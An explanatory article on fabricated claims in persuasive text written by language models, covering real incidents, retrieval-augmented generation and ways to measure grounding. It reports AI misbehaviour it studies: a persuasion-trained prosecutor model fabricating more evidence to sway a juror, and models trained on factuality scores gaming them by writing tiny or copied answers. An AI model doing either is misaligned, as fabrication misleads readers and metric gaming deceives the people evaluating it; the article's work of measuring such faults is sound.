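# Does retrieval reduce fabricated claims in persuasive text written by language models, and how is grounding measured?

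## How persuasive text comes to contain false claims, and what retrieval is meant to change

Large language models are programs that learn statistical patterns from very large collections of text and write new text in response to an instruction, called a prompt. Businesses, charities and campaigns use them to write persuasive text, which aims to change what a reader believes, buys or does. Examples include advertisements, property listings, fundraising appeals and political arguments. The writing is fluent but sometimes contains false or unsupported claims, which researchers call hallucinations. A common remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds relevant documents or records and gives them to the model to draw on when writing.

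How much retrieval can help depends on how the false claim got into the text. Two well-publicised cases went wrong in different ways.

### Two invented schools and a borrowed statistic

In 2024 a New South Wales branch of the Australian estate agency LJ Hooker advertised a rental home in Farley with a description that ChatGPT had written. The listing, quoted in Williams's *Can AI craft compelling property listings?* (2025), praised the home's "proximity to excellent educational institutions" and named Farley Primary School and Farley High School, neither of which exists. The agency fixed the listing after Guardian Australia contacted it, according to the OECD's *LJ Hooker Apologizes for AI-Generated Real Estate Listing Error* (2024), an entry in a public database of AI incidents.

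The second case comes from the 2025 Super Bowl, for which Google released 50 advertisements, one for each American state, showing small businesses using its Gemini model. In the Wisconsin advertisement, the owner of a cheese shop asks Gemini for help describing Gouda, and the text on screen gives Gouda's share as "50 to 60 percent of the world's cheese consumption". Ivanova (2025), in *A Super Bowl ad featuring Google’s Gemini AI contained a whopper*, found no reliable world figure, but an agricultural economist at Cornell thought Gouda was "almost assuredly" not the most widely eaten cheese. In the United States, it falls outside the top ten.

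When a blogger pointed out the error, the Google executive Jerry Dischler replied that it was not a hallucination. "Gemini is grounded in the Web", he wrote in a post quoted in the BBC's *Google remakes Super Bowl ad after AI cheese gaffe*, adding that multiple sites carried the figure. The shop's owner, Ken McNulty, agreed in WPR's *Wisconsin Cheese Mart featured in national Super Bowl ad* that the number came from another website. Google still removed the figure from the advertisement.

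Reporters then found the same product description in archived copies of the shop's site, where it had appeared since at least 2020, according to Harrison Dupré's *Google’s Super Bowl Ad Accidentally Shows Its AI Simply Plagiarizing*, which credits The Verge with the discovery. Bard, the chatbot that became Gemini, came out in 2023, so Gemini was not the original author. Google may have staged the scene, or Gemini may have reproduced the old copy, with or without a hint in the prompt. Gizmodo's *Google’s AI Super Bowl Ad Fiasco Somehow Gets Worse* went somewhat further than this evidence supports when it concluded that the example "wasn't grounded in anything" because the text had not come from Gemini at all. Google's defence holds up only if Gemini did find the words somewhere, quite possibly on the page of Google's own customer.

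The Gouda advertisement is therefore almost worthless as evidence about Gemini, but it is still a good example of a false claim that has a source. No one has produced a source for the false claims about the Farley schools.

A text is *grounded*, or faithful, when an agreed source set supports its claims, and *factual* when its claims are true. The source set is the documents or records used to check the text. The Gouda figure is not factual, but it is grounded if the source set is the open web. It is no longer grounded if the source set is a table of national consumption statistics. Any measurement of grounding therefore means little unless the reader knows which source set was used.

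Researchers don't always distinguish faithfulness from factuality. Murakami, Hoshino and Zhang (2023), in *Natural Language Generation for Advertising*, use "hallucination" for text that is unfaithful to its input, and note that other researchers divide hallucinations into factual and non-factual ones. *When Context Misleads* (2026) treats faithfulness and factuality as a trade-off in RAG. It proposes a method for resolving conflicts between the user's prompt, the retrieved text and what the model learned in training, on the grounds that retrieved text should not be automatically trusted or distrusted.

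### Why models invent details

False statements in the training data are part of the explanation, but a model would invent things even without them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove this for models fresh from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word. Their argument compares writing with judging. Any model can serve as a judge of validity: call a statement valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability, and invalid otherwise. Up to some small correction terms, Kalai and colleagues show that

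rate of errors in generated text ≥ 2 × rate of errors in judging validity.

A language model will write invalid statements wherever they are hard to tell from valid ones. Models rarely get spelling and grammar wrong because these follow patterns, but facts such as birthdays do not. For these arbitrary facts, the error rate is at least roughly the share that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It will rarely get a country's capital wrong, because that fact appears thousands of times.

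The schools nearest to a house in Farley look like a birthday in this respect. That a local school often takes the name of its suburb is, on the other hand, an easy pattern. "Farley High School" is about what one would expect from a system that had the pattern and lacked the fact. (This is a reconstruction, since neither account of the incident gives the prompt.)

Later stages of training reduce such errors, but the usual tests reward guessing. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a score but never lower it. If a wrong answer instead loses L points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds L/(1 + L). That threshold is zero with no penalty, 50% with L = 1, and 90% with L = 9. An earlier version of the work, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues,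 2025), adds that bluffs tend to be specific, such as "September 30" where an honest answer would be "sometime in autumn".

The problem seems worse in persuasive writing than on the exam, because an invented testimonial may sell a product as well as a real one, while a wrong exam answer scores nothing. People who write briefs also typically ask for details they haven't supplied. For example, "Write a warm, specific listing for a three-bedroom house in Farley" requires neighbourhood details but includes none.

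Models usually don't point out when a question lacks information they need. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tested five models on questions with a key piece of information removed. They asked for clarification or declined 33.7% of the time and answered the rest. In 469 cases, a model answered both the complete and the incomplete version of a question. It was right only on the complete version in 97 of these cases, and right only on the incomplete version in 20.

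The output format a prompt asks for can also greatly affect how often a model fabricates. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) showed thirteen models a social media post with 12,400 likes and no visible replies, and asked how people were reacting. Any concrete answer is invented, so scoring is straightforward. GPT-5.5 invented an answer in 1 of 40 trials when asked for a few sentences of prose, and in 40 of 40 when asked to fill in a form with a required field for the crowd's sentiment. Ten of the thirteen models invented an answer every time with the required field. With that form, an explicit instruction not to infer sentiment had no effect on four of the six models that received it.

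These tests did not involve advertising, so the analogy needs some care. In a second test, on support tickets whose phone calls had not been transcribed, GPT-5.5 filled in the required sentiment field in all 20 trials but never invented a customer quotation. It wrote that no quotation was available, because a free-text field has room for that. An advertisement is also free text, but nobody would publish one with such a note in it, so a brief that demands three testimonials probably works more like the required sentiment field than the free-text quotation field. This conjecture would be easy to test.

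Sometimes the prompt explicitly permits fabrication. In *Tailored Truths* (2025), a study of debates between people and models, researchers told GPT-4o-mini to persuade with realistic statistics and their sources, and allowed it to fabricate them where no real ones existed. They found it easy to get false statistics this way.

Older advertising software had less opportunity to introduce false claims. Murakami and colleagues describe early systems that inserted a keyword into a fixed template ("Purchase Your Dream Vehicle") and others that copied sentences from the advertiser's landing page, the page a reader reaches by clicking. A system that copied sentences could choose the wrong one but couldn't invent one. Once neural networks began to compose new sentences, researchers found phrases such as "free shipping" and "official site" in advertisements for businesses whose pages didn't support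 them. These phrases are attractive, and some developers were training their models to attract clicks. The survey reports that 5 to 10% of the texts from one such system had unfaithful content. This figure counts advertisements with at least one bad claim, so it doesn't show how many each contained.

### Sorting the sentences of an advertisement

The term "unsupported" covers several faults. Suppose a language model writes an advertisement for a desk lamp from a product record with three entries: three brightness levels, a two-year guarantee, and a note that the lamp may reduce eye strain during evening reading.

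| Sentence in the advertisement | What the record contains | Type |
|---|---|---|
| "You will fall in love with this lamp." | Nothing, and nothing could settle it | Puffery |
| "Choose from three brightness levels." | Three brightness levels | Supported claim |
| "Our five-year guarantee covers every part." | A two-year guarantee | Contradiction |
| "It prevents eye strain." | "May reduce eye strain" | Overclaim |
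| "Delivery is free." | Nothing about delivery | Addition, possibly true |
| "Ines, a night nurse, threw out her old lamp within a week." | No customers | Addition, fabricated |

Someone who has only the record can't tell which of the two additions is true. If the shop does deliver free of charge, that sentence is factual but ungrounded, unlike the Gouda figure, which is grounded but false. The sentence about Ines is both ungrounded and false, because she doesn't exist. Only evidence from outside the record can distinguish the two sentences, and a checker that counts both as errors will overstate how much the model invents.

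Researchers use other names for these types and draw the boundaries differently. Gumaan (2025), in *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models*, calls a contradiction an intrinsic hallucination and an addition an extrinsic one. Gumaan's written definition counts a claim as extrinsic only if it is absent from the input and no accessible source can verify it. The formula that follows omits the second condition and requires only that the input does not entail the claim. The sentence about free delivery is therefore a hallucination under the formula, but not under the written definition if the shop's delivery page confirms it.

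Overclaims are the hardest to classify. "Prevents" doesn't directly contradict "may reduce", but it doesn't follow from it either, so Gumaan's formula puts the sentence in the same class as the imaginary nurse. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) separates the two. It defines evidence fabrication as introducing a claim with no basis in the evidence provided, and misrepresentation as distorting something that is there. This division seems more useful for persuasive text, because a fabricated claim has to be removed, while an exaggerated one can be corrected by restoring the "may".

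Puffery is praise too vague to check, and it appears in the same sentences as checkable claims. In "excellent educational institutions", the word "excellent" is puffery, but the phrase also implies that the institutions exist. "The lamp everyone is talking about" is also puffery, but the similar-sounding "the best-selling lamp in its class" is a claim that sales figures could refute.

U.S. advertising law draws a similar line. The Federal Trade Commission requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before the advertisement runs, but not for vague praise that nobody would take as fact. A claim that turns out to be true still breaks the rule if the advertiser had no evidence for it when the advertisement ran. The rule in effect requires grounding in good evidence, and a website that repeats a number with no data behind it would be weak support for the claim about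 half the world's cheese. Human copywriters have trouble with this too. *Accelerate Creation of Product Claims Using Generative AI* (2025), which describes a prototype tool for drafting product claims, cites research showing that a significant proportion of product advertisements lack accurate or sufficient scientific citations.

### How retrieval works

Retrieval is meant to supply the missing fact so that the model doesn't have to guess. *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage* (2026) divides the procedure into two phases, which the Farley listing can illustrate.

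The first phase happens before anyone asks for a listing. The agency assembles a source set, such as its property records and the state's register of schools. Software splits the documents into short passages, called chunks. A second model, the embedding model, turns each chunk into a long list of numbers, so that chunks with similar meanings get similar numbers. The software stores these lists in an index.

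The second phase begins with the request:

1. The software turns the agent's request into a search query, such as "schools near Farley".
2. It searches the index for the chunks whose numbers lie closest to those of the query.
3. It keeps a fixed number of them.
4. It puts the selected chunks into the prompt, next to the instruction and the request.
5. The model writes the text.

*LIT-RAGBench* (2026) puts this compactly. Let q be the user's request, f the step that turns it into a query, R the search, G the model that writes, and τ the task instruction. Then

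C = R(f(q)) and y = G(τ, q, C),

where C is the set of retrieved chunks and y is the finished text. C contains some chunks that bear on the request and some that don't, and nothing guarantees that the search has found all the relevant ones.

G is the same kind of model as before. Retrieval changes what goes into the prompt but doesn't restrict what the model writes. If the school register is missing from the source set, or the search misses the right entry, the model is still asked for neighbourhood detail it lacks, as ChatGPT was with the original listing. If the search returns schools in a different Farley, the model may faithfully report those. *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction* (Geissler, Carella and colleagues, 2026) calls it a fundamental problem to assess whether retrieved text supports the answer or misguides the model with irrelevant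 information.

Three different arrangements go by the name of retrieval or grounding, and they fail differently.

The main appeal of *retrieving before writing*, the procedure described above, is that it can supply persuasive text with facts that the brief left out. However, the search takes place before anyone knows which claims the text will make.

*Retrieving after writing* starts from a draft. In Gumaan's version, the model writes, a detection step looks for doubtful claims, and the system then looks up the relevant facts and corrects the text. The search can be much more precise because there is now a definite claim to check, such as whether Farley High School exists. This approach is weakest when the search finds nothing. It is then unclear what to do, because the claim may be invented or the source set may just be too small.

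*Pasting in a record* means copying data about a product or house into the prompt. It involves no real search, because the system already knows which item the text is about. *LLMs for Customized Marketing Content Generation and Evaluation at Scale* (2025) describes its system as retrieval-augmented and grounds its advertisements in real-time product data. AI Realtor, an experimental system for property listings, likewise starts from listing data. Such records are usually accurate about the item itself, but they are short. If a record has nothing on the neighbourhood or on happy customers, the model may still invent claims about them.

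None of the three would have caught the Gouda figure if the source set had been the open web or the shop's own website, because a search would have found the number and a checker would have passed it. Catching that kind of error requires a better source set.

A model may have all the evidence in its prompt and still invent more. Wei and colleagues tested a situation close to this, using records of criminal trials at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. A small model played the prosecutor, with a fixed list of evidence and three turns to persuade a second model, the juror, to convict. The juror's model also served separately as an auditor, picking out claims in the arguments that had no basis in the list. Before any special training, and with an initially sceptical juror, the prosecutor fabricated about one claim per trial. The researchers then trained it with a reward based almost entirely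 on how far it moved the juror. After 100 training steps, it fabricated more than six claims per trial.

These were small models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and a language model did the counting, so the exact numbers shouldn't carry much weight. The direction of the result still suggests that supplying the facts isn't enough, because the starting figure wasn't zero. Wei and colleagues also found that fabrication was among the tactics most strongly associated with persuading a juror, though honest tactics such as logical appeal were associated with persuasion too. When asked whether their own fabricated claims were true, the models wrongly accepted more of them in the middle of the argument than outside it. This is a reason to check drafts in a separate step, outside the persuasive task.

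Measuring what retrieval itself contributes requires a no-retrieval arm, in which the same system performs the same writing tasks without the retrieved material. Even then, it is hard to make retrieval the only difference between the arms. The question-answering experiments in *R³AG* (2026) include both arms. With retrieval, the prompt contains five documents and an instruction to answer from them. Without it, the prompt instructs the model to answer from its own knowledge. The prompts therefore differ in their instructions as well as their documents, and the phrase "based on your own knowledge" comes close to permitting the model to guess.

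## How claims are extracted, checked and counted

Researchers who measure grounding mostly follow the same procedure. They split a text into claims, set aside those that can't be checked, find evidence for each remaining claim, decide whether the evidence supports it, and compute a score. Every step involves a choice, and these choices can change the same text's score by more than 20 percentage points.

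Take the desk lamp again, this time with a longer description and a fuller product record:

> Meet the lamp your desk has been waiting for. Its aluminium arm reaches 40 centimetres and folds flat. Choose from three brightness levels and three colours. The mercury-free bulb lasts 25,000 hours, and the base has a USB port. It prevents eye strain. Made in Portugal, it comes with a five-year guarantee and free delivery. Reading has never felt so good, and you will never want another lamp.

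The record lists a folding aluminium arm with a 40-centimetre reach, three brightness levels, three colours, a mercury-free LED bulb with a 25,000-hour life, a USB port in the base, manufacture in Portugal and a two-year guarantee. It also includes a note that the lamp may reduce eye strain during evening reading.

Without the puffery in the first and last sentences, the description makes twelve claims. Nine match the record, and the claims about eye strain, the guarantee and delivery again do not. The share of supported claims is therefore 9/12, or 75%, and the claim-level rate of unsupported claims is 25%. Other reasonable choices give other numbers:

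| What the researcher does | Supported | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Checks the twelve claims against the product record | 9 of 12 | 75% |
| Keeps three pieces of puffery and marks them unsupported | 9 of 15 | 60% |
| Keeps the puffery and marks it supported | 12 of 15 | 80% |
| Checks the five factual sentences whole, and fails any with a bad part | 3 of 5 | 60% |
| Adds four trivial claims, such as "the lamp has an arm" | 13 of 16 | 81% |
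| Adds a claim that the text only implies | 9 of 13 | 69% |
| Adds the shop's delivery page, which confirms free delivery, to the source set | 10 of 12 | 83% |

No LED bulb contains mercury, so "mercury-free" is true, but a buyer may take it to mean that rival LED bulbs do contain it. A checker that looks only at stated claims will pass the sentence and miss this false implied claim.

### Finding the claims

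The usual unit for checking claims is the "atomic fact", a short sentence that conveys one piece of information. *FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) introduced it and split biographies into atomic facts rather than whole sentences because 40% of the sentences ChatGPT wrote for the study mixed supported and unsupported facts. Any single label for such a sentence would be wrong about part of it.

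Later researchers found that the splitting step often goes wrong. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) ran four extraction methods, including their own, Claimify, on the same answers from Microsoft's Copilot, using the same language model each time. They then broke each sentence into smaller details, labelled each detail as checkable or not, and compared the labelled details with the extracted claims.

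| Method | Claims extracted | Claims that follow from the text | Checkable details missed | Uncheckable details included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 43.9% | 3.1% |
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 12.4% | 11.2% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 12.6% | 73.8% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 7.8% | 80.5% |

The longest list has almost four times as many claims as the shortest, so two researchers could report very different scores for the same text just because they used different lists. A language model labelled which details the claims covered, and Metropolitansky and Larson agreed with 97% of its decisions in the 80 sentences they reviewed by hand.

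Their example of a mixed sentence is "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes". A good extractor keeps the claim about the number of stars and stripes and drops "iconic". Such sentences are common in advertising. An extractor that discards "excellent educational institutions" as opinion also discards the invented claim about schools in Farley, which raises the listing's score.

It is probably best to leave puffery out of the score and report the amount separately. Counting it as unsupported penalises a style of writing, but counting it as supported is worse because the writer can then raise the score by adding praise.

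Implied claims are harder to extract, and none of the four methods was built to find them. Min and colleagues warn that their score may not suit human-written text that contains "intentional or implicit deception". Claimify discards sentences whose meaning readers would be unlikely to agree on, which is sensible for an encyclopaedic answer but less so for an advertisement, which may be ambiguous on purpose. For now, a person has to write down what a typical buyer would conclude from the text and check those conclusions as additional claims. It seems wise to report these claims separately, since two people will rarely produce the same list.

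Smaller claims also lose context. If an extractor shortens "may reduce eye strain during evening reading" to "may reduce eye strain", a checker might search for evidence about office work and reach a different verdict. Extractors do seem good at restating the claims they keep. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two authors checked 410 extracted claims by hand and found one factual error and 13 claims that made no sense without the surrounding text. The larger danger is that extractors omit some claims, which then go unchecked.

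In *TriQua*, Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026) try to keep both the detail and the context by storing a core statement with separate qualifiers, such as a date or a place, and scoring each part. The lamp's guarantee would become "the lamp has a guarantee" (supported) and "for five years" (unsupported). If only that claim changed, the description would score 10 of 13, or 77%. This score reflects more fairly how much the model got right, but the unsupported detail still matters to a customer whose lamp breaks in year four.

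Findings differ on whether short claims should be split at all. *CREDENCE* (2026) reports that splitting raised fact-checking accuracy on all five of its test sets, by between 0.2 and 25.8 percentage points, with the largest gain on complex scientific claims. On another collection of short claims, Liu and colleagues found that checking each claim whole worked better overall than any of three splitting methods. The checker in *CREDENCE* had 8 billion parameters, while the two that Liu and colleagues used had 122 and 397 billion. Splitting probably helps a small checker, while a large one can handle a compound claim whole, so splitting mostly introduces errors. But leaving claims whole also carries a risk. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes a recurring error in which a checker accepted a multi-part claim when the evidence supported only some of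 its parts.

### Three scores

FActScore is the simplest of the standard scores. For a text y with a list of atomic facts A, and a source set C,

f(y) = (number of facts in A that C supports) / (number of facts in A).

A model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the prompts it responds to, leaving out any it declines. The definition rests on three assumptions: nobody would dispute whether the source set supports a fact, all facts matter equally, and the source set doesn't contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they come reasonably close to meeting these assumptions. Advertisements meet them less well. In the lamp description, the colour range and the claim about eye strain count equally, although only the claim about eye strain is likely to interest a regulator.

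Human annotators scored InstructGPT at 42.5%, ChatGPT at 58.3% and Perplexity, which had a search engine, at 71.5%. ChatGPT and Perplexity are different products, so the gap between their scores doesn't isolate the effect of search. Perplexity's citations were also a poor guide to which sentences were supported, since 36.0% of supported sentences and 37.6% of unsupported sentences had one.

The Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE), published in 2024, extended the method beyond biographies. A language model splits the text into individual facts, rewrites each one so that it stands alone, discards those irrelevant to the question, and searches Google for evidence. SAFE also introduced a score, F1@K, that accounts for how many supported facts a text contains.

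Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, kept that score and changed the extraction. Their method keeps only claims that someone could verify, and reads neighbouring sentences for context so that it needs no separate rewriting step. If a text has T claims, of which S are supported, then

precision P = S/T,

recall R = min(S/K, 1),

F1@K = 2PR/(P + R), or zero if S = 0.

K is the number of supported claims a text needs for full recall. Song and colleagues set it to the median number of claims per text across all tested models in each subject area. A model's VeriScore is its average F1@K.

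The lamp description has P = 0.75, but the same description gets a different F1@K for each value of K. If K is 12, recall and F1@K are also 0.75. If K is 9, recall rises to 1 and F1@K to 0.86. If the other models in the comparison are wordy and K is 18, F1@K falls to 0.60. Papers also define K differently. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes it as the median number of supported claims, which would usually be smaller.

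Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, used VeriScore to compare five methods of training models to be more factual. Adding or removing models from the comparison changed K enough to move F1@K by more than 0.1 for identical texts. Scoring the texts twice produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. When they checked biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points for the methods that produced long texts, and the ranking of the methods changed.

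### Scoring higher by saying less

A description can score high on precision with very few claims, a weakness that F1@K is meant to correct. If the lamp description is cut to "Choose from three brightness levels", precision rises from 75% to 100% because the only remaining claim is supported. With K = 12, F1@K drops to 0.15.

Models can learn this shortcut in training. One of the five methods that Amatya and colleagues tested produced biographies about one sentence long, with an average of 0.4 supported claims each, compared with 12 for the untrained model. These biographies had the highest precision in the comparison, 37.4%, and the lowest F1@K. On a second task, the same method's precision was 10.1% when texts with no claims counted as zero and 78.1% when they were left out.

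Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, showed the effect in a retrieval system. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model to maximise the share of sentences that its retrieved passages supported. The share rose from 87.1% to 98.9%, while the average answer shrank from 74 words to 14. The proportion of each answer copied word for word from the passages rose from 39% to 73%, and the answers contained the correct information less often. When the researchers added a penalty for copying, the model declined to answer 64.5% of the questions.

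A copied sentence is supported almost by definition, so a high score is weak evidence about the sentences the model composed itself. Before training, those sentences were unsupported 3.7 times as often as copied ones. Copying may still be acceptable in an advertisement, since a shop would rather have its specifications repeated than embellished.

Padding can raise precision too. *Core* (2024) found that several metrics of this kind give high scores to obvious or repetitive text. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), training a model on precision alone raised its precision by 24.7 points and also increased the number of supported facts. But its answers won only 43.5% of comparisons with the original model's, apparently because some of the added facts were irrelevant.

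F1@K penalises very short answers, but Song and colleagues acknowledge that it favours long answers even when length isn't wanted. A six-word advertisement, for example, shouldn't score lower for leaving out the guarantee. For persuasive text, it seems better to report precision together with the number of supported and unsupported claims per text. Min and colleagues likewise recommend reporting the average number of facts and the share of prompts the model declined to answer alongside the score.

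The claim count matters especially when measuring the effect of retrieval. Suppose a model without retrieval writes four claims about a lamp, one of them unsupported. Retrieval gives it more material, and it writes twelve claims, two of them unsupported. Precision rises from 75% to 83%, but the number of unsupported claims the customer sees doubles.

### Who or what does the checking

Researchers still test the other checkers against human judgments. Min and colleagues paid freelancers about $4 to check each biography, which contained roughly 26 to 41 facts. At that rate, the lamp description would cost between one and two dollars to check. When two freelancers labelled the same biographies, they agreed on 88 to 96% of the facts, depending on which model had written the biographies.

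Agreement can be much lower on less tidy material. In Amatya and colleagues' study, two authors independently labelled 300 claims and agreed on 78%. Both thought 24 of the 300 weren't claims at all. People also miss evidence in unexpected places. In a sample of 30 facts that Min and colleagues' annotators had marked unsupported, three were mislabelled, typically because the supporting information wasn't on the person's own Wikipedia page.

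An entailment classifier, a model trained to predict whether one passage follows from another, is a much smaller and cheaper alternative. Traditional versions label each pair of passages "entailed", "contradicted" or "neutral", and some newer ones return a single number. They are fast, but they output no explanation and many accept only short inputs.

A language-model judge is a general-purpose model given written grading instructions. It can follow a detailed rubric and explain its verdict, but it may apply the rubric too literally or hardly at all.

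Jing, Billa and Godbout (2024), in *On A Scale From 1 to 5*, compared these two kinds of checker at the travel company Expedia, using texts from four production tasks. Three tasks involved summarizing customer chats or hotel reviews. The fourth was closer to advertising. For this task, Claude 3 Haiku wrote 108 property headlines and descriptions from structured records of amenities and other details. The model could choose expressive verbs and adjectives, but its facts had to come from the record.

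Since the production texts contained few errors, the researchers had GPT-4o introduce more. In one version it altered a fact in each sentence, and in another it added an outside fact and left the rest unchanged. For example, it added a mention of a nearby church to "Cozy 1-bedroom vacation home steps to One World Trade Center". The checkers then graded each text from 1 (highly unfaithful) to 5 (highly faithful). The average grades below come from a further test on 51 five-sentence chat summaries, and the times and prices are per text.

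| Checker | Original text | A fact altered in every sentence | A fact added to every sentence | Seconds | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4.90 | 1.06 | 1.29 | 6.82 | $0.0452 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.92 | 1.12 | 1.27 | 1.85 | $0.0013 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.35 | 1.00 | 1.55 | 1.08 | $0.0003 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.62 | 1.07 | 1.96 | 2.02 | $0.0003 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.00 | 4.65 | 4.35 | 1.94 | $0.0004 |
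| HHEM, an entailment classifier | 4.25 | 1.55 | 3.27 | 0.007 | Not given |
| HHEM after training on additions | 4.16 | 1.15 | 1.08 | 0.007 | Not given |

Claude 3 Haiku accepted nearly all the texts and Llama 3.1 8B almost none. The standard classifier caught contradictions well but gave a fairly high score of 3.27 to texts with an invented addition in every sentence. This is a serious weakness for advertising, where such additions include made-up customers and unlisted benefits. Some extra training on artificial examples fixed it, but Jing and colleagues found that too much of this training easily produced a classifier that rejected any creative wording.

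All the checkers had trouble with the property descriptions. The rubric penalised adjectives without a basis in the source, but the writing task allowed the model to invent them, so the judges marked down text that followed its instructions. One judge gave a text the lowest possible grade partly because it had "all-inclusive atmosphere" where the source had "all inclusive". These are old models, and a current one would surely do better on most of this, but a better model won't help if the rubric and the writing task conflict over invented adjectives.

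Small specialised checkers can be as accurate as large general models when the task is only to compare a claim with a document. *HalluGuard* (Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues, 2025) lists results on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of claim-document pairs labelled by people. The scores are balanced accuracy, the average of a checker's accuracy on supported claims and on unsupported claims, so guessing scores 50%. MiniCheck, a specialised checker with 7 billion parameters, scored 77.4%, compared with 77.2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 75.9% for GPT-4o.

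Judges that search for their own evidence tend to be too strict. When Amatya and colleagues tested VeriScore on claims where both their annotators agreed, it was right about 97% of those it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. This may be because such systems often mark a claim "unsupported" when ten search results are inconclusive. In Song and colleagues' own study of 320 claims, human annotators found supporting evidence in the search results for 55% of the claims and contradicting evidence for 2.8%. The results for the rest were inconclusive.

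Rule lists are the cheapest checkers. A shop might block the words "cures" and "prevents", or require every number in the text to appear in the record. In the lamp text, these two rules would catch the claim about eye strain and the five-year guarantee. They would miss free delivery, because nobody thought to list it, and "puts an end to tired eyes", because it contains no blocked word. The number rule would also wrongly flag "40 centimetres" if the record gave the arm's reach as 0.4 metres. Rules work best for a few phrases that are always forbidden, but they are a poor way to estimate an overall error rate.

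Combining several of these makes sense. Jing and colleagues suggest using a fast model for the first pass and a stronger one to write explanations for the people who do the final audit.

### From claims to whole texts

A publisher often cares less about the share of bad claims than about the share of advertisements that contain one. If each of n claims is unsupported with probability p, and the errors are independent, then

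text-level rate = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each claim independently has a 2% chance of being fabricated, a description with twelve claims has a 1 − 0.98¹² = 21.5% chance of containing at least one fabrication. Even at this low claim-level rate, about one description in five needs correcting.

A text-level rate can also be converted to a claim-level rate. The survey by Murakami and colleagues gave a text-level rate of 5 to 10% for one advertising system. At 10%, the claim-level rate would be about 3.5% if each advertisement made three claims, and 0.9% if each made twelve. Comparing a text-level rate from short search advertisements with one from long property listings is therefore almost meaningless without the claim counts.

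Errors are seldom independent. Min and colleagues found that facts later in a biography were wrong more often, partly because one error leads to the next. They also found that ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for well-known people to 16% for the most obscure. The same is probably true of product descriptions, since an incomplete record for a lamp can lead a model to invent several details at once.

Such clustering lowers the text-level rate for a given claim-level rate. If a tenth of the products have poor records and a 20% error rate, and the rest have no errors, the overall claim-level rate is still 2%, but only 9.3% of the descriptions contain an error. The text-level rate would be as low as 2% if every description with an error had all twelve claims wrong, and as high as 24% if no description had more than one error. Since the same claim-level rate is compatible with anything in between,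 it is best to count the texts that contain errors directly instead of converting.

Clustering also makes results less certain than they look, because 1,200 claims from 100 descriptions carry less information than 1,200 unrelated claims. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of scientific papers, accounts for this by resampling whole papers to compute its margins of error. A study of advertisements could likewise resample whole texts.

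### Correcting for the checker's mistakes

A checker's flagged rate includes false alarms and leaves out the errors it missed. If t is the true rate of unsupported claims, d the detection rate (the share of unsupported claims that the checker flags) and f the false-alarm rate (the share of supported claims that it flags), then

flagged rate = d × t + f × (1 − t).

Solving for t gives

true rate = (flagged rate − f) / (d − f).

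This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language-model judges. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes the same correction and a way to calculate its margin of error.

Suppose a checker flags 8% of all claims, and is known to flag 80% of unsupported claims and 5% of supported ones. The true rate of unsupported claims is (0.08 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05) = 4%, half the flagged rate. Out of 1,000 claims, 40 are unsupported, and the checker flags 32 of them. It also flags 48 of the 960 supported claims. So 48 of its 80 flags are wrong, although it misclassifies only about 6% of all claims.

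The correction is only as accurate as the estimates of d and f, which come from a sample of human-labelled claims. In this example, the true rate would be 6.5% if the false-alarm rate were 3% instead of 5%, and 1.4% if it were 7%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the result becomes unstable when d is only slightly larger than f. When the flagged rate is below the false-alarm rate, the formula gives a negative number, which researchers usually replace with zero.

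If a checker flags nothing, no formula can recover the true rate from the flagged rate of zero, and a developer might easily mistake that zero for a good result. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examines a language-model judge monitoring transaction agents in a live service, describes a batch in which the judge flagged nothing.

The labelled sample also has to resemble the texts under study. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) points out that error rates from a convenient validation set are misleading when some kinds of content are systematically harder to judge. Jing and colleagues' difficulty with adjectives suggests that persuasive text is harder to judge in this way. A checker tested on news summaries could have a far higher false-alarm rate on property listings.

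Error rates per claim also differ from error rates per text. If a checker wrongly flags 5% of correct claims and its mistakes are independent, it would flag at least one claim in 46% of error-free descriptions with twelve claims each, so a company that rewrites every flagged text would rewrite nearly half of its error-free ones.

Checker error also distorts comparisons between a system with retrieval and its no-retrieval arm. If retrieval halves the true rate of unsupported claims from 8% to 4%, the checker above would report a fall from 11% to 8%, a reduction of only about a quarter. This can be corrected if d and f are the same in both arms, but they may well differ. Text written with retrieval tends to copy its sources, and copied sentences are easy to approve, so the false-alarm rate could be lower in that arm. Retrieval would then seem to help even if the true rate hadn't changed. To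 rule this out, people need to label a sample of claims from each arm.

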